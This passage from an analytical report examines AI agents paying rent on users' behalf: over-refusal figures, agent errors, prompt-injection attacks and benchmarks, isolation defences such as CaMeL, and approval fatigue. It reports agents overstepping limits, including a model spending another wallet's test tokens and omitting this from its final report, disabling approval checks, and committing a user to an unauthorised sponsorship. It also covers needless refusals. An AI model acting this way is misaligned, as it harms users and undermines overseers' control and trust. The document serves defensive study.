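OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks. If each model had been tested on 300 transaction tasks, chance could plausibly explain the difference between 7.4 and 4.3 percent, but not between 38.0 and 6.8 percent. The transaction rates must refer to a subset of the tasks, because Sol's rate for all unintended outcomes was only 18.8 percent without the policy.

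A rate of 4.3 percent means about one unauthorised transaction in every 23 tasks. OpenAI chose difficult tasks, so the rate may not apply to rent payments in general. But it shows that an agent can get a perfect score for asking on simpler tests and still fail on harder ones. For instance, if a tenant with two saved payees called "M. Lee" writes "pay Lee the usual", the agent could treat that as approval to pay either of them.

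OpenAI also ran a harder selection of these tests on dots, which made severe errors in 0.84 percent of cases overall. This rate isn't directly comparable to Astra's overall rate of 3.0 percent, because the tasks were different and the rate for dots includes only severe errors.

### Needless refusals

Operator scored 55 percent for avoiding needless refusals, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4o, on a test that OpenAI had developed for ChatGPT. The test used conversations, not tasks on a bank's website, so it doesn't show how often Operator would have refused to look up a balance.

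In its tests of agent tasks, OpenAI reported an over-refusal rate of 13 percent for the o3 version of Operator, down from 30 percent for the original. The o3 version also refused more of the forbidden transfers (98 percent, up from 92), so it seems to be better at telling forbidden requests from acceptable ones.

Even a moderate over-refusal rate can make most of an agent's refusals needless. Suppose 5 of a tenant's 100 requests are forbidden transfers. An agent with the o3 version's scores would refuse about 5 of those transfers and about 12 of the 95 permitted requests, so roughly 7 in 10 of its refusals would be needless. The real share of needless refusals is probably lower, because tests of over-refusal usually over-represent requests that look suspicious. Still, a tenant whose agent keeps refusing harmless requests may switch to a less careful product.

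More recent figures for bank tasks are scarce. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors while handling harmful ones more safely. It also cautions that GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, may get some of its high safety scores because it tends to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

OpenAI measured both kinds of error for the second model that reviews what dots do. To test whether the reviewer blocked what it should, OpenAI edited real runs by its employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the part of the user's message that had permitted it. Each category had 30 such cases, and one of the categories was financial commitments. To estimate how often the reviewer blocked actions needlessly, OpenAI also gave it 5,000 unedited requests from employees. Some of those may have deserved to be blocked,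 so the share it blocked is an upper limit on the share it blocked needlessly.

### The agent's mistakes and the user's

Without safeguards, Operator's model made 13 errors in OpenAI's 100 everyday tasks. With so few tasks, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 21 percent. The five more serious errors were a misaddressed email, a medication reminder set for the wrong date, two bulk removals of email labels, and a wrong item in a food order. Several have equivalents in payments, such as the wrong payee or the wrong date.

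OpenAI said that confirmations reduced the risk from such errors by about 90 percent. Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. The two figures are close, so OpenAI may have assumed that users almost always spot the mistake when asked. The section after next examines whether they do.

OpenAI didn't give the same 100 tasks to people, so we can't tell whether they would have made fewer than 13 errors. In The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, Kyle Wild, a software engineer who uses agents to pay parking tickets, points out that human employees make mistakes too. A tenant deciding whether to use an agent would need to know how often they mistype an account number themselves.

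In all these cases, the user's request was fine and the agent got it wrong. But an agent can also do exactly what the tenant asked when the tenant has made a mistake. The agent could catch many such mistakes using information it may already be able to see.

| Mistake in the request | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | The tenant names the previous landlord | The new lease |
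| Extra zero | The tenant types $12,000 instead of $1,200 | The lease, or last month's payment |
| Duplicate | The tenant has already paid this month | The bank's list of recent and pending payments |
| Outdated instruction | A monthly request continues after the tenant moves out | The lease's end date, or recent emails |

Tests of refusals and confirmations don't measure whether an agent looks for information that could reveal a mistake. An agent that asks "Shall I send $12,000 to your landlord?" passes a confirmation test, but a tenant who has just typed an extra zero may well approve the payment. It would be more useful for the agent to say "This is ten times what you paid last month."

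Checking has drawbacks. An agent that questions every unusual amount would annoy a tenant who really owes a $3,000 deposit, and one that searches the tenant's email for evidence sees more private information and more text that an attacker could have written. It makes sense to check most carefully when a mistake would be expensive and the evidence is easy to find. The list of recent payments is easy to check because the agent is already logged in to the bank.

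One of OpenAI's tests for dots comes fairly close to this problem. The tasks included notifications that encouraged the agent to draw unsupported conclusions or take inappropriate actions, and the test measured whether it checked the evidence and stayed within what the user had authorised. An equivalent for rent might be a reminder that the payment is overdue when the bank's records show that it has gone through. OpenAI found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks, which puts an upper bound of about 2 percent on the rate of such behaviour.

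Agents probably find it harder to catch a user's mistakes than misleading notifications. Developers train agents to follow their users' instructions and to treat other text with suspicion, so an agent has less reason to doubt "pay $12,000" when it comes from the tenant. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, users began with mistaken requests but corrected each one partway through. The experiments therefore measured how well agents respond to a correction, which is easier than noticing the mistake without help.

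An agent that can't check something should also tell the user. OpenAI tested this by giving models tasks that would normally need a web search while the search tool was unavailable. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in 77.8 percent of its final answers, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6 percent. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to prevent this behaviour, so Sol's rate in ChatGPT may have been much lower. The same failure could easily cause a double payment. If the bank's list of recent payments doesn't load and the agent doesn't say so, the tenant may assume that the agent has ruled out a duplicate.

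### Spending from somebody else's wallet

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent someone else's digital tokens to finish a programming task. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, and its report became public in October.

The task was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes part of the assignment, which was to replace placeholder addresses with working contracts on Sepolia. A contract here is a program that runs on a blockchain, and Sepolia is a network for testing contracts before using them on Ethereum. Putting a contract on Sepolia requires a small fee in test tokens, which have no monetary value.

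OpenAI "supplied no funded wallet", according to the report quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, and had not given the model permission to spend from accounts it found itself. The model then looked for wallets it could open. Software can calculate a wallet's private keys from a list of words called a recovery phrase, and anyone with the keys can spend what the wallet holds. Some recovery phrases are widely known because developers use them for testing. The model wrote a script that worked out accounts from these phrases, checked the balances of 362 addresses and found one with enough tokens.

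Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's reasoning, which considers whether using the funds is ethical, concludes that they are "effectively abandoned" and notes that Sepolia tokens are worthless. The model then spent the tokens and reported in its final answer that the task was complete, without stating whose tokens it had used.

Engadget describes this omission as hiding the act, which may go too far, since the reasoning quoted in these articles contains no plan to conceal anything. Still, a user who read only the final answer would not have known there was anything to object to, and OpenAI took three months to find out.

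The case is useful because the financial harm was close to zero. In the report that The Block quotes, OpenAI concluded that the model had substituted its own estimate of the harm for the owner's consent. The expected-value model for choosing between acting, asking and refusing has the same weakness if a developer applies it too broadly. It compares gains and losses, so with a loss of zero it would favor going ahead. The agent should first establish whether it is allowed to use the money, which is a separate question.

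An agent asked to pay rent might find that the tenant's account is nearly empty but that the tenant can also log in to a parent's account. It could reason that the parent would not mind lending $1,200 for a few days. That may be true, but the decision isn't the agent's to make. A rule to refuse transfer requests might not help, because the request itself could be harmless. The research model's user, for example, had asked for working software, and the spending was only a step towards it.

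The case involved an internal research model, so it doesn't show how often a consumer product would do the same. Protos reports that OpenAI has since added safeguards to prevent live internet access in similar cases, and monitoring that alerts its security team if a model gets access anyway.

OpenAI has roughly estimated how often its models overstep in ordinary programming work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees and had each model produce a new final turn, with simulated tool responses. A monitoring model then flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135 percent) and 34 for GPT-6 Astra (0.063 percent). In one of Astra's flagged tasks, an employee wanted an hourly helper to monitor and fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and switched off the requirement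 to approve each action.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour mainly to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. Astra improved in most respects, but the monitor flagged it more often than Sol for searching for passwords, access keys and other credentials. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, against 2.8 percent for Sol, so its record in real use might be worse. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

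A separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggests that explicit limits help a great deal. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often asked for permission first, but in some runs it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after identifying them as automated in its reasoning. A payment agent likewise needs to avoid treating a tenant's out-of-office reply as approval to send the rent.

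### The Davos sponsorship

An agent can also commit its user to a payment without using a bank account. In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small startup in San Francisco, asked an agent on a platform called Tasklet to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed. The Star reports that the agent searched for people connected with the event, texted them and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had secured a place but had also agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), against Heyneman's original instructions.

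Heyneman couldn't pay. When he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. The article doesn't give the exact wording of his instructions or establish whether the agent's promise was legally binding. It is also unclear how much of the €4,000 he would have had to pay anyway.

Neither a ban on transfers nor a rule about checkouts would have stopped the agent, because no money moved while Heyneman slept. The agent agreed to the expensive sponsorship in a message. Andrew Lee, the chief executive of the company that makes Tasklet, suggested letting an agent draft any number of emails but requiring the user's approval to send them. If that rule had also covered text messages, Heyneman could have rejected the sponsorship. But the negotiation would have stopped at the first message until he woke up, and much of the agent's appeal was that it worked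 through the night. A narrower rule would let the agent arrange a coffee by itself but require approval for any message that agrees to a price. The agent would then have to recognise such messages, including a reply to a sponsorship offer that says only "yes, that works for us".

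## Can an attacker make an agent move money?

Sebastian Heyneman's agent promised 24,000 francs even though nobody was trying to cheat him. An attacker who wants the tenant's $1,200 has at least four ways to get it through an agent, and a refusal rule works better against some than others.

| Route | Who instructs the agent | Does a ban on transfers help? | Does asking the user help? |
|---|---|---|---|
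| Arguing the agent out of its rule | Whoever is using the tenant's account | Yes, if the agent sticks to it | No, if the attacker is the one who answers |
| Prompt injection | A page, email or file that the agent reads | Yes, if the agent recognises the action as a transfer | Yes, if the tenant notices the change |
| Scam | The tenant, who believes the scammer | Yes, but it also blocks honest payments | Rarely, because the tenant wants to pay |
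| Stolen session or controls | The thief | Only if the thief still needs the model | No, if the thief controls the approvals |

A ban on transfers applies no matter who asks. An agent that pays only when its user wants it to must first work out whether a request reflects the user's wishes or someone else's, and most attackers try to mislead it about this.

### Arguing an agent out of its rule

In November 2024, an online game called Freysa offered a cryptocurrency prize pool to anyone who could persuade an AI agent to release it. Players paid to send messages to the agent, a language model that controlled the pool and had instructions never to release the money. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78 percent more, and 70 percent of the fees went into the pool. Willison writes in *0xfreysa/agent*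 that he trusts this contest more than most of its kind because anyone could inspect the prompt and source code.

After 482 messages from 195 players, the model released $47,316. It had misinterpreted what its payment function did and so failed to recognize that the rule applied, rather than rejecting the rule itself. A second game with a similar rule ended in much the same way, with a prize of about $12,900. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) classes the first game as an incident that harmed property, although the players had paid for the chance to cause the transfer.

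The design was as much at fault as the model, because the model's decision was the only check on a transfer. A harness that paid only addresses on a fixed list would have kept all 195 players from taking the prize.

Newer models are harder to talk out of their instructions, at least in short exchanges. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99 percent of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. Attacks have worked better in longer conversations, though. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that the testing firm Promptfoo got GPT-5.2 to break its rules in 4.3 percent of cases at baseline and in 78.5 percent when the attack ran over several turns. GPT-5.2 is an older model, and neither result is specific to bank transfers.

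A thief who has got into the tenant's ChatGPT account would have to argue the agent out of a ban in the same way. But the tenant may argue too, because the rent is due on Friday. The agent can't reliably tell the two apart, so if the tenant can talk it out of the ban, the thief can too.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

A prompt injection reaches the agent through a page, an email or a file, so the attacker doesn't need access to the tenant's account. In the rent example, planted text could tell the agent to make an extra payment, or it could give a false account number for the payment the tenant requested. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in a document, but a false account number is harder to defend against because the tenant has asked the agent to take the number from the document.

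*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures such attacks in a set of simulated services, including a bank. The banking agent has 11 tools, including ones for making payments and summarising statements. The researchers wrote 16 tasks for the user, such as paying a bill whose details are in a text file, and 9 goals for the attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. They paired every task with every goal, which gave 144 banking tests out of 629 overall.

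In each test, the agent encounters the attacker's text while working on the user's task. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's goal was met. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool it too. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. This shows whether the agent is able to carry out the goal, since an agent that can't use the payment tool will appear secure only because it can't make the transfer.

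Across all four services, the best single attack succeeded against GPT-4o in up to 47.7 percent of tests. Choosing the best of four attacks for each test added about ten percentage points. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, presumably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection diverted them to it.

A year later, consumer products did better but still failed often on some attacks. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95 percent of tests with its visual browser, compared with 82 and 89 percent for the two versions of Operator. When the attack required the agent to fetch private data, ChatGPT agent resisted in only 67 percent of tests, compared with 75 percent for the newer Operator. These scores are for the model alone, without the monitors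 that ran alongside it.

Data theft matters here because an account number can be enough for a thief to attempt a debit. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) uses AgentDojo's banking tasks to study this kind of theft. A ban on transfers wouldn't prevent this theft, because the agent only has to reveal a number.

An attack can also take effect later. Princeton researchers redirected transfers by planting false memories in agents built with ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents can be manipulated into giving away your crypto* (2025) reports that defences written into the prompt did not reliably stop the attacks and that the false memories could persist from one interaction to the next. A rent agent that stored a false account number in September could use it in October, even if the tenant had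 since deleted the email it came from. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off, mainly to keep attackers from extracting the information stored there.

### What recent tests show

The security firm Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to hijack agents, and turns the successful attacks into a benchmark. The attackers' goals include making unauthorised financial transactions and stealing or destroying data. OpenAI reports results on 1,810 of these attacks from early 2026. Attackers had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts per scenario against GPT-6 Astra, and a 27.0 percent chance against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

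In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports lower figures on an attack set from the first quarter of the year. Within 15 attempts, Opus 5 failed 2.0 percent of the time, the earlier Opus 4.8 failed 5.5 percent of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark failed 16.5 percent of the time. Anthropic's 2.0 percent is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 8.5 percent, because OpenAI's attack set was probably harder. Sol failed 20.0 percent of the time in Anthropic's report and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's. Gray Swan is an outside firm, but the companies whose models it tested reported both sets of results.

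Anthropic designed the published test that comes closest to a tenant's browser agent. It has 129 simulated environments, and professional testers get 10 attempts to attack the agent in each. Anthropic ran its own models both without safeguards and in "auto mode", which adds probes that flag malicious incoming content and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table shows the results for models that reason before acting.

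| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments breached without safeguards | Environments breached in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. Nearly a third of the attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 on its own, but none succeeded when it ran in auto mode. Anthropic had earlier reported an attack success rate of 1.4 percent for a browser agent running Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards of the time, against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. It called even a 1 percent rate a meaningful risk and said no browser agent was immune.

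The "may" in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is justified. The result, no breaches in 129 environments, applies to auto mode in Anthropic's own software. Even if real websites resemble the test, the true share of environments that an attacker could breach might be as high as about 2 percent (3/129). An attacker who studied auto mode for a month might also find something that these testers missed. Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025).

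In Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. But in tests of agents without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests from its users less often than any other model compared. So a model can get better at ignoring a planted email without getting better at refusing a thief who has the tenant's password. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) mainly covers their cybersecurity skills.

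OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, with email attacks whose goals included diverting payments. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks written by another model. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, the attacking model repeatedly refined one email using feedback on the dot's responses, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

Those results are impressive, but the number of attacks overstates how much they show. All the attacks came from versions of one model, GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injections. If we count the 100 runs instead of the 16,600 emails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent per run. Human testers did find some weaknesses. OpenAI changed its confirmation policy in response but said at launch that it was still addressing known vulnerabilities. It judged them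 acceptable because the attacks usually took a lot of preparation, needed very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to repeat.

Not every company publishes such figures. According to a VentureBeat comparison from around May 2026, Google had released no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A tenant choosing between agents therefore could not compare all of them on this measure.

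### Why small rates add up

In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect injection, in which the attacker's instructions are placed in third-party content, Sol resisted the attack in 96.23 percent of queries and Astra in 99.79 percent. Astra's failure rate was therefore about one-eighteenth of Sol's. But attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts against Astra would have about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The chance would reach 50 percent after about 18 attempts against Sol and about 330 against Astra.

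The Freysa game is a reminder of how this can end. The model held out against 481 of 482 messages, which is also 99.79 percent, and lost the whole prize. (The match with Astra's score is a coincidence, and the attacks were of a different kind.)

Real attempts are not independent, however, and tests that allow several attempts show how much this matters. The Decoder reports Gray Swan's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, and the other figures are in Anthropic's card.

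| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates grow more slowly than they would if attempts were independent, mainly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, with 200 attack attempts on each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54 percent), all in a single task, where about 1 attempt in 13 worked. If the successes had been spread at random across the tasks, attackers would have broken about 9 of the 14.

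The average rate may therefore not match any tenant's actual risk. If the agent handles the bank's website and the landlord's emails well, the thousandth attack may be no more dangerous than the first, but a dozen attempts may be enough to succeed if the tenant uses a website that confuses the model.

Other factors also affect the rate. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up the agent, and that each attempt adds to the risk of detection. A company that notices an attack can block it for all its users. In some tests, the agent is certain to read the attack, whereas most of the tenant's web pages don't contain one.

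Attackers also don't need to fool any particular tenant's agent. Suppose someone sends a false change of bank details to 1,000 tenants with agents, and each agent has a 0.21 percent chance of falling for it. On average, 2.1 of the attempts will succeed, whether or not they are independent. But many of these agents run the same model, so an email that fools one may well fool hundreds, while most emails fool none. A company may therefore see no losses for months and then many in one afternoon.

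If an agent is banned from making transfers, an attacker who wants an extra payment has to make it follow the planted instruction and also either break the ban or fail to notice that the ban applies. The ban still allows purchases, though, so an attacker who can't get a transfer may settle for having the agent order something from the attacker's own shop.

### When the user believes the scammer

The fraudulent landlord in the rent example doesn't have to fool the agent, because the tenant wants to pay. Making the agent more resistant to prompt injection would not help. Only a ban that applies even when the tenant wants to pay, like ChatGPT agent's, would stop the agent from sending the money. But the tenant can still pay through the bank's app, so the ban prevents the loss only if the delay or refusal makes the tenant reconsider. Banks also run their own scam checks, which a later section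 covers.

None of the injection tests above measures how agents respond to a deceived user. In those tests, an attack succeeds when the agent departs from the user's request, but an agent that pays a fraudster for a deceived user is doing what the user asked. A useful test would give agents a mix of honest and fraudulent rent requests, put evidence of the fraud where the agent could find it, and count both the frauds the agent questioned and the honest payments it delayed.

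An attacker can also combine a scam with an injection. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing that contains hidden instructions to recommend that hotel. A listing for a fake flat could do the same to an agent helping the tenant find a home. The agent would recommend the flat, and the tenant, trusting the recommendation, would ask it to pay the deposit. That request would look like any other request from the user.

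### When a thief takes the session or the controls

A thief who steals the agent's logged-in bank session, or the bank password that the tenant gave the agent, can send money from the bank's website without involving the model. A ban on transfers in the model doesn't help because the agent never gets a chance to refuse. Protection has to come from short, safely stored sessions and whatever checks the bank makes.

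The bank may not notice that anything has changed. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) cites a senior bank official who told Axios that banks have trouble telling whether account activity comes from an agent the customer authorised or one that has gone rogue. A thief using a stolen session could presumably go unnoticed for the same reason.

A ban on transfers can still help if the thief controls the agent but not the bank session. For example, somebody who picks up the tenant's unlocked phone can write to OpenClaw as the tenant, but a model that refuses all transfers would refuse the thief's request too. A thief who can also access the agent's settings might first loosen the rules or add a payee to an approved list. This is a good reason to require a fresh login, on a different device if possible, for any change that makes the agent more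 permissive.

### Defences that don't rely on the model's judgement

The refusals and most of the resistance described so far depend on a model recognising an attack. Another approach is to assume that some attacks will fool the model and to limit what it can do when that happens.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version of this defence. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, it picks the tools its task needs, and the software removes the rest. An agent summarising emails, for example, can read them but not send them. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5 percent. But it fails when the task needs the same tool the attacker wants to use, which was true of 17 percent of the tests. Paying the rent is such a task, because the agent needs the payment tool to do it.

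CaMeL, a design from 2025, controls how the agent uses each tool as well as which tools it has. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a concrete form of the "dual LLM" pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work from the user's request, and a separate model, with no power to act, reads the untrusted material. Here is how it might handle the rent:

1. The tenant writes "Pay October's rent, $1,200, to my landlord. The account number is in the lease." The planning model sees this request but not the lease. It writes a short program that opens the lease, extracts the account number and pays $1,200 to that account.
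2. The reading model looks through the lease and returns an account number. If the lease contains a planted instruction to send $3,000 to somebody else, the reading model has no payment tool to do it with. The instruction can't change the plan either, because the planning model never reads it.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin. The $1,200 came from the tenant, and the account number came from the lease.
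4. Before making the payment, the software checks these labels against a policy. The policy might say that an account number must come from the tenant or from the bank's list of saved payees. This number came from a document, so the software stops and asks the tenant.

The software in the last step doesn't judge whether the lease looks genuine, so a more persuasive forgery doesn't help the attacker at that step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which limits what the whole program can access. A sandbox that allows email can't stop an agent from putting private data into a plausible message, while CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from.

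These protections reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that, on AgentDojo's tests, CaMeL was substantially more secure than removing unneeded tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. Some of that loss comes from planning before reading. If the lease says that tenants must pay through an online portal, a program written to make a bank transfer can't switch to the portal. An ordinary agent would read the sentence and open the portal, but it could do the same if an attacker had written the sentence.

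CaMeL also doesn't correct false information. If its policy accepted account numbers from the lease, and an attacker had altered the number there, the software would pay the attacker exactly $1,200. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noted that isolated designs remain vulnerable when the attacker only wants to change the result of a single step. For rent, that is probably the most worrying attack. The policy therefore has to be especially strict about payees, which means more questions for the tenant.

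*Operationalizing CaMeL* raises a more technical problem with the plans, which are programs written in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Some of Python's features rule out strong guarantees because they make it hard to check in advance where a program could send its data. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simpler rules, for example one in which every loop has a fixed limit.

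In systems with several agents, an instruction planted in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to a second agent that trusts the first. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* aims to extend the protection to these systems. This would matter for dots and their subagents.

Most consumer agents would be hard to fit into this design because CaMeL checks recognisable actions, such as "pay this amount to this account", and an agent on a bank's website issues only clicks and keystrokes. Banks could solve this problem by offering agents a payment function. Until then, a harness that can read the account number on the payment form can still make the most useful check, which is whether the payee is on the approved list described earlier.

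Neither approach would protect the tenant from the fraudulent landlord. If the tenant enters the scammer's account number or adds it to the list of approved payees, the software treats it as trusted because it came from the user.

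## Does asking the user for approval catch the errors?

Asking the user for approval catches few errors when the agent asks often and the errors are hard to see. In an experiment run for Anthropic, paid testers stopped only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. People seem to take more care over questions that are rare and easy to understand.

### What the 90 percent estimate assumes

When an agent prepares a rent payment and asks the tenant to confirm it, the tenant avoids most of the work, and the tenant, who knows the landlord, still makes the final decision. When OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation, the user could review what it had done, correct a mistake or redirect it. If an agent refuses the task, the tenant has to do the whole job by hand.

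In January 2025, OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 percent. It didn't explain how it made the estimate or describe any test of whether users notice mistakes. Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. If its mistakes were spread evenly across those cases, users would have had to catch 98 percent of the mistakes they were asked to approve (0.90 / 0.92) to cut the risk by 90 percent. If they caught half, the risk would have fallen by 46 percent.

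A 98 percent catch rate is plausible for only some mistakes. A user could spot a wrong email recipient in a one-line question that included the name. Bulk changes to a mailbox are harder to check. In a sample confirmation published by OpenAI, Operator tells the user that it has selected all the emails under a label and is about to delete them. The user can't tell from that message whether Operator selected the right ones.

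Most tenants know how much their rent is, so when asked to approve a payment, they have a good chance of noticing $12,000 instead of $1,200. But hardly anyone knows their landlord's account number by heart, so they are less likely to notice if it is wrong.

### How people answer permission prompts

The best evidence on how people approve an agent's actions comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent.

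A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent. To measure attention, researchers have to insert, without warning, a command that the user should reject.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when asked for approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved commands as they went. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. They rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

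The decline fits approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them once they become frequent. People similarly stop reading browser warnings about unsafe websites after many false alarms.

The 13.6 percent figure probably understates how well a tenant would check a payment. The testers were not protecting their own computers or money, and a command is harder to read than "pay $12,000". Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it used the study to justify having software approve actions instead of users. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, while a wrong digit in an account number is much harder to notice.

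If Operator's users had caught 13.6 percent of the mistakes it asked about, confirmations would have cut the risk by about 13 percent instead of 90 percent. In the earlier model of the $1,200 payment, asking for approval at that catch rate is the best choice only when about 0.31 to 0.43 percent of transfers are wrong. At a catch rate of 5 percent, asking is never the best choice.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them for the work ahead, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This shows that the same people don't approve everything, but 39 percent isn't a rate of catching errors, because people can reject a plan when they would prefer another approach. Plans come up less often than commands and concern what the user wants, which the user knows best.

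If the agent asks the tenant to approve the rent payment and nothing else that day, the tenant may well read the question, but after forty requests to approve a click, the tenant will probably approve it like the others. Asking about harmless steps therefore makes the question about the payment less useful.

Users may still miss some errors when the agent asks for approval only before payments, because errors may be rare. If one rent payment in a hundred is wrong, a tenant who pays monthly will go about eight years, on average, before the first wrong one, and by then will be approving the payment out of habit.

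### Approving less and interrupting more

Some users stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop checking every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

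The numbers don't show that these users catch more errors, though that interpretation is reasonable. Someone who is asked to approve every action can object at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Users also interrupt for different reasons. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The study doesn't establish how many interruptions came in time to prevent damage.

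Watching also suits programming better than banking. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit noticed a minute later, but a tenant who notices a wrong account number a minute after an instant payment can only ask for the money back. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. For the rent, that moment is just before the agent clicks "submit", so the agent still has to pause there.

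An agent that asked for approval only at such moments would rarely ask. Claude judged 0.8 percent of about a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models to be irreversible. Asking only about those would mean one question per 125 actions on average. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and an agent that pays bills all day would have to ask much more often.

Agents can also stop to ask when they are unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps if the agent notices that the tenant has two payees with similar names, but not if a forged email has convinced it that it has the right account.

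### What a confirmation of the rent should show

"Shall I pay your rent now?" is a poor question because the tenant would answer yes whether or not the payment was correct. A useful confirmation shows the details that would differ if something had gone wrong.

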